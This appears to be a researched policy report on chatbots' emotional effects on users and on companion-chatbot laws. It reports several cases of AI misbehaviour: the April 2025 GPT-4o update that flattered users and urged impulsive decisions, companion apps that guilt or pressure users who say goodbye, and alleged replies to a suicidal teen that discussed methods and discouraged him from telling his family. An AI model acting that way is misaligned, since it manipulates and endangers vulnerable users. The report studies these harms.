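OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a general assistant, but it is now far more popular than Character.AI among Americans who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes. In May 2025, just after withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI wrote that it was seeing more people use the chatbot for deeply personal advice than it had a year earlier.

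### The update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. It praised people excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend, rewrote the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

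OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's models first learn from a large set of ideal answers. They then go through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to a prompt, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reward accuracy or safety, and others reward answers that users like. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

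Suppose a man writes that his sister was wrong to be hurt by one of his jokes. One answer agrees that she overreacted, and another asks how the joke might have sounded to her. If people in his position more often give a thumbs-up to the answer that agrees, training on those ratings will push the model towards agreement in similar conversations, even if nobody at the company wants it to flatter users. OpenAI thinks the new signal from these ratings, combined with other changes, weakened its main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

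Pre-launch checks missed the sycophancy partly because they also relied on users' approval. OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but their work did not yet affect launch decisions. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a model if its personality causes concern.

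OpenAI does not appear to have published any estimate of how the update affected users. Other research provides some evidence that such flattery changes behaviour. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict.

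### The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab

A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a randomised trial of how ChatGPT affects its users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people with an average age of 40 to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, spoke to a voice with a neutral, professional manner, or spoke to a more expressive voice. They either chose their own topics or received a daily prompt, which was personal (such as what they felt most grateful for) or impersonal (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). The personal prompts imitated use of a companion app, and the impersonal ones imitated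 use of an assistant.

Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (including distress at being separated from it), and compulsive use that causes problems in daily life. The differences between the groups were small. For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke to ChatGPT ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed. The difference in loneliness was about 0.05 standard deviations (SD) or less. People with personal prompts ended slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics.

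The researchers adjusted these results for how long people used ChatGPT, so even these are not purely randomised comparisons. People with the expressive voice chose to use it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. Comparing people with equal usage may therefore mean comparing a typical speaker with an unusually keen typist.

The most widely repeated finding was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons between groups, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk. A woman whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier, go out less and talk to ChatGPT for longer, and her answers would look the same as if the chatbot had isolated her. The researchers adjusted for how lonely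 people were at the start, but that does not account for what happened to them afterwards. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign some people to talk for longer than others. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the questions the researchers registered in advance, which concerned voices and topics.

Across all nine groups, people became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. The trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both.

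### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, estimates the percentage of users who showed signs of serious distress in their conversations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so even 0.1% of them would be more than 800,000 people.

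| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The rows overlap, because one person can show more than one sign. OpenAI's description of emotional reliance is close to the one used here.

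To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had clinicians review them, and used them to identify such conversations in ChatGPT's traffic. Because the signs are so rare, small errors can greatly distort the estimates. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, it would flag 800,000 people, two-thirds as many as the estimate for suicidal planning. It would also miss people who hid their distress. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to catch more real cases, and it warns that the estimates may change substantially.

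OpenAI's figures show how often ChatGPT is talking to somebody in danger, and therefore how much its replies matter. They do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About one American adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown by age.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that the newest version of GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, broke the company's guidelines on emotional reliance about 80% less often in real use than the August version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the score for acceptable replies on a set of difficult test conversations rose from 0.507 to 0.976. Clinicians judged that the new version gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in such conversations, though they agreed with one another only 71% to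 77% of the time across the company's tests as a whole.

These are real changes to the product, but OpenAI wrote the guidelines, designed the test and reported the score. In August it had described GPT-5 as a meaningful improvement on emotional reliance, but that version failed the harder October test about half the time. The test also scores only ChatGPT's replies, so a reply that encourages a lonely user to see her friends passes whether or not she goes.

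### Comfort in the moment, attachment over weeks

Short experiments generally support the companies' claim that chatbots comfort people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week. Participants felt less lonely after each conversation than before it, and on four of the seven days they felt significantly less lonely than a control group. They had underestimated how much the conversations would help.

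The researchers measured loneliness just before and after each conversation, so the benefit may last less than a day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a longer trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Overall, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more, several times larger than the effect of leaving Facebook, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

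The best experimental evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They took Llama 3.1, a model whose internal settings anyone can download, and found the direction in its internal calculations that corresponds to relationship-seeking. Adding that direction made the chatbot joke, claim feelings and confide in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot more businesslike. This method controls the strength of the behavior more finely than written instructions do, and users find it harder to persuade the chatbot to act differently.

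In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also assigned people at random to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics, and gave some of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. The table shows how many points each factor added on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm chatbot instead of cold | Personal topics instead of politics |
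|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the chatbot understood them | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | 14.5 | 5.7 |

A warm manner had the largest effect on whether the chatbot seemed like a friend, but talking about personal matters increased reliance more than warmth did. A rule that only forbade chatbots from acting like friends would therefore leave much of the reliance in place. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although participants noticed which chatbots had it.

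Over the month, the warm chatbot's appeal faded faster than people's attachment to it. People found warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones at the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, while users of the warm versions reported increasing sadness when the week's conversations ended. This bears directly on the April update because ratings given after a single conversation overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later. Kirk and colleagues also found that the most intensely affectionate version put people off. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that peak when the team placed 100 existing models on the same scale.

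The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that over the month they liked the chatbot less but missed it more. About one more person fitted this description for every 23 who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. That estimate is shaky because it passed only a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test, and because the category depends on small trends in people's weekly answers. Few of these participants would meet a clinical definition of dependency.

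The month of conversations did little for people's wellbeing. Warm and cold chatbots had the same effect on emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD. People who discussed personal matters ended the month 0.06 SD worse off than people who discussed politics. That gap is as large as the benefit of leaving Facebook, but it is between two groups of chatbot users. Compared with people in a separate study who had used the chatbot only once, those who discussed personal matters were no worse off and those who discussed politics were better off. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so they suggest only cautiously that emotional conversations might take time from something better without directly doing harm.

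Companies can also foster attachment by making it awkward to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and other researchers used software to pose as a human user on six companion apps, including Replika and Character.AI. The software said goodbye after a short conversation, and two people independently classified 200 replies from each app. Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, some pressed the user with questions, and some ignored the goodbye. More than a third of the replies from five of the apps used such tactics. In experiments with human participants, these replies greatly increased how much people kept chatting after saying goodbye, often out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

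Flourish, a wellbeing app and the sixth app in the farewell study, used none of these tactics. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial at several institutions in which participants used Flourish about 3.5 days a week, though only two were required. People in a trial may be more diligent than ordinary customers, but this is some evidence that an app can keep its users without such tactics. The farewell study did not test ChatGPT.

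### Year-long surveys and studies of teenagers

Trials of a few weeks cannot show what happens to somebody who talks to a chatbot for a year. Two 2026 surveys followed people for that long. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, covers more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later scored higher on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not predict feeling less connected. The researchers call their analysis exploratory. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study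 finds*.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued intensive use was linked to lower wellbeing at the end. Less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link. The effect through continued use was small, about 0.03 SD for each SD of initial intensity. Because the study measured chatbot use, time with other people and final wellbeing in the same survey, it cannot show whether chatbots crowded out friends or whether people who had lost touch with friends talked to chatbots instead. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return.

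Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of Reddit posts that found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts among Replika users than in comparison groups. The researchers present this as causal evidence, but many of the 18 users they interviewed had turned to a companion during a period of grief, loneliness or heartbreak, which is a reason to doubt that claim. To support it, a comparison group would have to match Replika users on the crisis that led them to the app as well as on their past posts.

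Research on teenagers is thinner. Nagata and colleagues found that most studies of adolescents measure them only once, and few follow them over time. One that did, a study of 3,843 Chinese adolescents, found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict worsening anxiety or depression. This fits better with unhappy teenagers seeking out chatbots than with chatbots making teenagers unhappy. But both could be true, and the researchers gathered their data before companion features became common in general assistants. The review also reports that young adults who used AI for emotional support had higher levels of depression and anxiety, whereas those who used it for learning had lower levels, so total hours of use may be a poor guide to risk.

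### Adam Raine and OpenAI's safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and came to confide in it. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from telling his family, and that no one had intervened although OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

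On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which listed weaknesses in its safeguards, chiefly that they could become less reliable in long conversations. That matters most for people who rely on ChatGPT for company, since they talk to it at length. A week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI announced a 120-day programme that included sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that reasons before it replies.

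OpenAI added parental controls at the end of September. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off its memory or voice, and receive an alert if the company detects signs that the teenager may be in serious danger. Linked teenage accounts also get stricter limits on sexual, romantic and violent role-play. Like Instagram's supervision tools, these controls protect only families who set them up, and a teenager can decline the link or open another account.

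In January 2026, OpenAI began to introduce age prediction, which does not depend on parents. Software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as their stated age, the age of the account and the times of day they use it. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings, and an adult can get the full version back by proving their age, for example with a selfie. Like Meta under its settlement, OpenAI is therefore somewhat worse off when it doesn't know a user's age. The company does not appear to have published how many teenagers the software mistakes for adults, the figure that Meta's settlement caps.

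OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, the model at the centre of these complaints. It first removed the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days because so many users objected to losing a chatbot they had bonded with. It permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that could be several hundred thousand people, and they were probably among the most attached. Retiring the model presumably made ChatGPT safer for new users, but it subjected those who still relied on it to the kind of sudden loss that had distressed Replika's users in 2023.

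Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued on the same day, 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent, an argument that resembles the states' case against Meta. California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

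Families' lawsuits against OpenAI are also proceeding together in San Francisco. There were 33 coordinated cases by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None appears to have produced a verdict. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families still finding out whether the company can be held legally responsible.

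### Faster evidence than for social media

Research on chatbots has moved much faster than research on social media did. OpenAI warned of emotional reliance in its GPT-4o safety report in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. The trial with MIT followed in March 2025, 28 months after the launch, and the British trial in December 2025. Facebook was 12 years old when a small trial first showed that leaving it made people feel better, and Instagram was more than 14 when a trial first isolated its effect.

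Chatbots are easier to study than social media. A researcher cannot build a private copy of Instagram, because people use it to see their friends, but one person can talk to a chatbot alone. Kirk and colleagues could test design changes by altering a model they had downloaded, without any company's permission, whereas only Meta could run such tests on Instagram. Researchers had also learned from the social media dispute to start early and recruit thousands of people.

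The comparison makes the chatbot research look somewhat stronger than it is, because its trials tested easier questions. The MIT and British trials compared one kind of chatbot with another. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent of the Facebook experiments, paying a large group of regular ChatGPT users to stop for a month and comparing their wellbeing with that of people who carried on. There is good experimental evidence that design and topic affect attachment within weeks, but no evidence yet that ChatGPT leaves its average user worse off than using no chatbot. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, likewise treats harms such as dependency as documented in some groups of users but not yet estimated across a population.

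Product changes have also made some of the findings outdated. OpenAI retired GPT-4o 11 months after publishing the trial that tested it. The British approach stays useful longer because researchers can place a new model on the same scale of warmth and compare it with the versions people used in the trial, but it cannot account for features that did not exist in 2025.

### What remains unmeasured

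The largest gap in the evidence concerns minors. The British trial enrolled adults, the average participant in the MIT trial was 40, and no trial lasting several weeks appears to have tested a companion or general assistant on children or teenagers. Adolescents may be more affected than adults, because they are still learning how friendships work and may be more likely to take a chatbot's sympathy at face value. This hypothesis is reasonable but unconfirmed, as the same hypothesis about Instagram was for more than a decade.

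Researchers could recruit teenagers who already confide in a chatbot, with their parents' consent, and assign half of them to a plainer version or pay half to take a break. This would avoid giving a companion to any child who didn't already have one. OpenAI could also use its own records to compare users on either side of 18, as Character.AI could have done, although OpenAI's age prediction will misjudge many people close to that age. OpenAI does not appear to have published any such comparison or said how many of the 1.2 million people who show heightened attachment in a given week are children.

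There is also little trial evidence on heavy users. Participants in the MIT trial averaged about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The families' lawsuits describe people who talked to it for hours. Finding no effect from five minutes a day provides little reassurance about such users, and an average across 2,000 ordinary adults can hide serious harm to a few. Even the largest trials are far too small to detect effects on rare outcomes such as suicide. To study those, researchers would need health records linked to usage data, which only the companies hold.

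ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes an Arizona State University study, funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health, that is following 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for 18 months. It should help show when digital interactions benefit or harm their relationships, mental health and schoolwork. The researchers were still recruiting in June 2026, so the last participants will not finish before the end of 2027, five years after ChatGPT's launch.

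## The first laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, eight years after Replika launched and three years after ChatGPT did. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. Both legislatures acted without trial evidence on teenagers, and there still appears to be none. Each state passed a stricter law in 2026 that begins to apply in 2027.

### What the 2025 laws require

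Both laws require operators, the companies that offer a companion to the public, to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law) requires an operator to make reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (AGORA, 2025) also requires a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and the operator must publish details of that protocol on its website.

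| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Everyone, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours of continuous use | Anyone who could reasonably mistake it for a person, and all known minors |
| Reminder to take a break | None | Known minors, every three hours of continuous use |
| Sexual material | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
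| Who can sue | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Anyone a violation injures, for at least $1,000 per violation |

New York's fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California's private lawsuits may be the stronger threat to companies, because $1,000 per violation adds up quickly if thousands of users sue together. But each user must show an actual injury, which is hard when the violation is a missing reminder.

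California's rule on sexual material covers only sexually explicit images and direct statements that the child should engage in sexual conduct. A chatbot that writes an explicit scene without telling the child to do anything may comply.

California's duties towards children also apply only when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor. COPPA's knowledge test gave general-audience companies a reason not to ask users their age, and this wording gives chatbot operators the same reason.

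From 1 July 2027, Californian operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The figures will be hard to interpret because a company could report more referrals if it had more users, better detection or a larger share of users in distress. The law does not require operators to report how many people the referrals reached or what happened to them.

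### Whether a general assistant counts

Suppose a 15-year-old girl uses ChatGPT for chemistry homework and, over several weeks, also tells it about a falling-out with her best friend. ChatGPT remembers the friend's name and comforts the girl whenever she brings up the subject.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by doing all three of these things: remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The girl's assistant does the first and the last. If it asks how she feels only after she mentions the quarrel, OpenAI could argue that its questions are not unprompted. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, which gives the company another defence.

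California's SB 243 defines companion chatbots by what they can do. It covers any system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but the girl's assistant plainly does more than that. The law therefore probably covers ChatGPT, though no court appears to have decided the question.

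The same breadth worries ordinary businesses. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the bill could affect a hotel's virtual concierge if guests enjoyed talking to it and kept the conversation going. Companies have lobbied over which products the laws cover as well as what duties they impose. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology firms have tried to word state rules to exempt some of their main products.

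### The vetoed bill and Adam's Law

In September 2025 California's legislature also passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), this included encouraging self-harm or violence, offering unsupervised therapy, having sexual conversations and excessive sycophancy. The legislature's analysis said that the bill's definition, taken largely from New York's, covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate a relationship, such as the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine had used.

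The phrase "not foreseeably capable" was the main problem. A language model generates each reply from probabilities, so a developer can make harmful replies rare but can hardly guarantee that they will never occur. Industry groups argued that companies would have to exclude everyone under 18, since even ordinary weight-loss advice could encourage an eating disorder that the user had never mentioned. In its letter asking for a veto, NetChoice (2025) predicted that companies would also withdraw educational tools.

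Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, saying it might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. He signed SB 243 instead and promised to work on a new bill. Tech Policy Press's *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* describes the outcome as largely a win for the industry groups that had lobbied against the stricter bill.

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, and OpenAI then proposed rival ballot measures. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into one, which Common Sense Media (2026) said would require age assurance and prevent manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance. This was a reversal for OpenAI, whose lobbyists had actively opposed the 2025 bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

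Legislators meanwhile wrote their own bill, SB 1119, and named it Adam's Law after Raine. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

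Adam's Law lets companies offer companions to children under a long list of conditions, most of which begin on 1 July 2027. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets defaults for under-18s that only a parent can change:

- one hour in a single session and two hours a day across all of a company's companions
- no push notifications
- no use of earlier conversations in later ones, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17

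The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering a child out of proportion to the context. This standard is much easier to meet than AB 1064's, because a company that has taken such measures does not break the law whenever its chatbot says the wrong thing.

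Companies must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion. An April version of the bill required annual independent audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026). The final law requires one every two years, starting by 2029 for existing products, and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. This almost certainly exempts small specialists such as the maker of Replika, so the audits will mostly apply to the companies behind general assistants.

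If a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide, it must either alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. If it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must alert parents whenever practicable. Lecher describes a duty to alert parents, but when the threat is of a suicide attempt, the company can choose the crisis line instead. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual harm.

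Adam's Law appears to leave a gap in protections for children. It repeals SB 243's duties towards known minors without giving a later date for the repeal, so under California's usual rule those duties end on 1 January 2027. The new protections start six months later. In between, the state will still require a crisis protocol, but no longer break reminders for children or measures to keep sexual images from them.

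### New York's 2026 law and the other states

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's new law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits twelve "unsafe" features for users under 18. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a chatbot may not suggest that it is human or feels emotions, imply a personal relationship with a child, offer personal opinions, flatter, or encourage secrecy. The list also includes sexually explicit material and the promotion of suicide or disordered eating.

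This law covers almost any conversational AI product that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts chatbots for customer service, efficiency or research only if they cannot discuss anything else. The law covers the homework assistant in the earlier example.

New York also reversed the knowledge test. A company must treat every user as a minor and withhold the twelve features until it has used an approved method to determine that the user is an adult. It can accept a user's word that she is under 18, but not that she is an adult. Companies must offer more than one way to establish age, including one that needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

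Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called New York's bill "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined. For example, if a pupil asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, a chatbot's reply of "I think the second one is lovely" might count as both a personal opinion and flattery. California's test of disproportionate praise at least allows a compliment that the paragraph deserves.

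New York's rule on memory bars a chatbot from using anything about a child's health or personal life that it learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. If a boy described suicidal thoughts on Monday night and wrote on Tuesday that he had "made up his mind", the law as written would prevent the chatbot from connecting the two messages. California's memory rule has an exception for a child's safety. New York's attorney general can issue regulations, which may address this problem.

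*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. By July 2026, 12 states, including New York, California and most recently Hawaii, had passed some kind of chatbot safety law (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

Most of these laws fall into three types. The simplest follow the 2025 model and require notices and crisis referrals. Washington's 2026 law, which also takes effect in January 2027, adds limits on manipulative ways of keeping children talking. Adam's Law relies on risk assessments, audits and parental controls, while New York's new law bans specific behaviour. Gluck said that California's and New York's approaches could serve as models for other states when their legislatures return in 2027.

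### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

No federal law deals specifically with companion chatbots. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, the day before Character.AI announced its own restrictions. It would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbot companies verify every user's age, and require a notice every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human. As of early December 2026, neither the GUARD Act nor the CHATBOT Act, another bill on children's use of chatbots, appears to have become law.

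Senators have continued to propose bills. In June 2026, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act to create a national framework for chatbot safety (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and bar romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

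The House of Representatives passed a package of children's online safety measures on 29 June by a large majority, but differences with the Senate's versions left its future unclear (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026)). In August a Senate committee approved four bills on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

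Attempts to override state laws have also stalled. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a national law that would override state AI laws other than child protections. Laws that also cover adults, such as New York's notice requirement, are therefore more vulnerable to a federal override than rules for minors.

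The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry on 11 September 2025, ordering Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companions for harm, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. It used a power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry could give the public data that outside researchers lack, including how often children use companions and what the companies know about the effects. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

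### China, Australia, the EU and the UK

China has gone furthest in regulating emotional design for adults as well as children. Its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft required companies to remind users that they were talking to AI, prompt a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user threatened suicide. It also barred companies from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Interim measures took effect on 15 July 2026.

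Australia regulates companions through industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025 and that took effect on 9 March 2026. Companies must keep under-18s from sexual, self-harm and similar content, and must check ages where a chatbot can produce it. A company that breaches a code faces fines of up to A$49.5 million, the same maximum as under the social media age limit. The codes cover harmful conversations but not emotional attachment, so a companion that is affectionate but never explicit can still accept a 13-year-old.

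The European Union has no law specifically on AI companions. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned systems that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age. The ban could apply to a companion that pressured lonely users to stay, but a regulator would have to show such harm. Since August 2026 companies have also had to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for both companions and social media, but its resolution has no legal force.

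In Britain, the rules for a companion app depend on how it works. The communications regulator, Ofcom, has said that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that users create and share with one another, as on Character.AI, and chatbots that search the web. A companion that does neither falls outside most of the Act, although it must check users' ages if it produces pornography. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. The children's design code already applies to the data that a companion collects, but it was not written with companion chatbots in mind.

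### Do the provisions work?

No study appears to have measured how either 2025 law affected people's chatbot use or wellbeing. The evidence on each kind of provision comes from other settings.

#### Disclosure

The most common provision, a reminder that the chatbot is not human, has the weakest support. Many users already know this. Replika's enthusiasts knew they were talking to software and still ranked it ahead of a close friend.

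Experiments suggest that much of a chatbot's emotional effect remains even when people know it is a chatbot. Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) had 98 people talk about their feelings to a partner described as either a chatbot or a person. A person wrote the replies in both cases. Participants benefited as much from opening up to the supposed chatbot as to the human. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found that labelling a reply as AI made people feel less heard, so labels do have some effect. Neither experiment measured whether repeated reminders reduce reliance over weeks, as legislators hope.

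Reminders that a chatbot is not human might also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more. For someone with nobody else to talk to, it could also worsen loneliness. Their argument rests on related research rather than studies of the reminders themselves.

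The question is less pressing because the notice repeats only every three hours, so few people will see it more than once in a session. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. Heavy users like those in the families' lawsuits would see the repeated notice, but nobody has tested it on such users.

#### Crisis response

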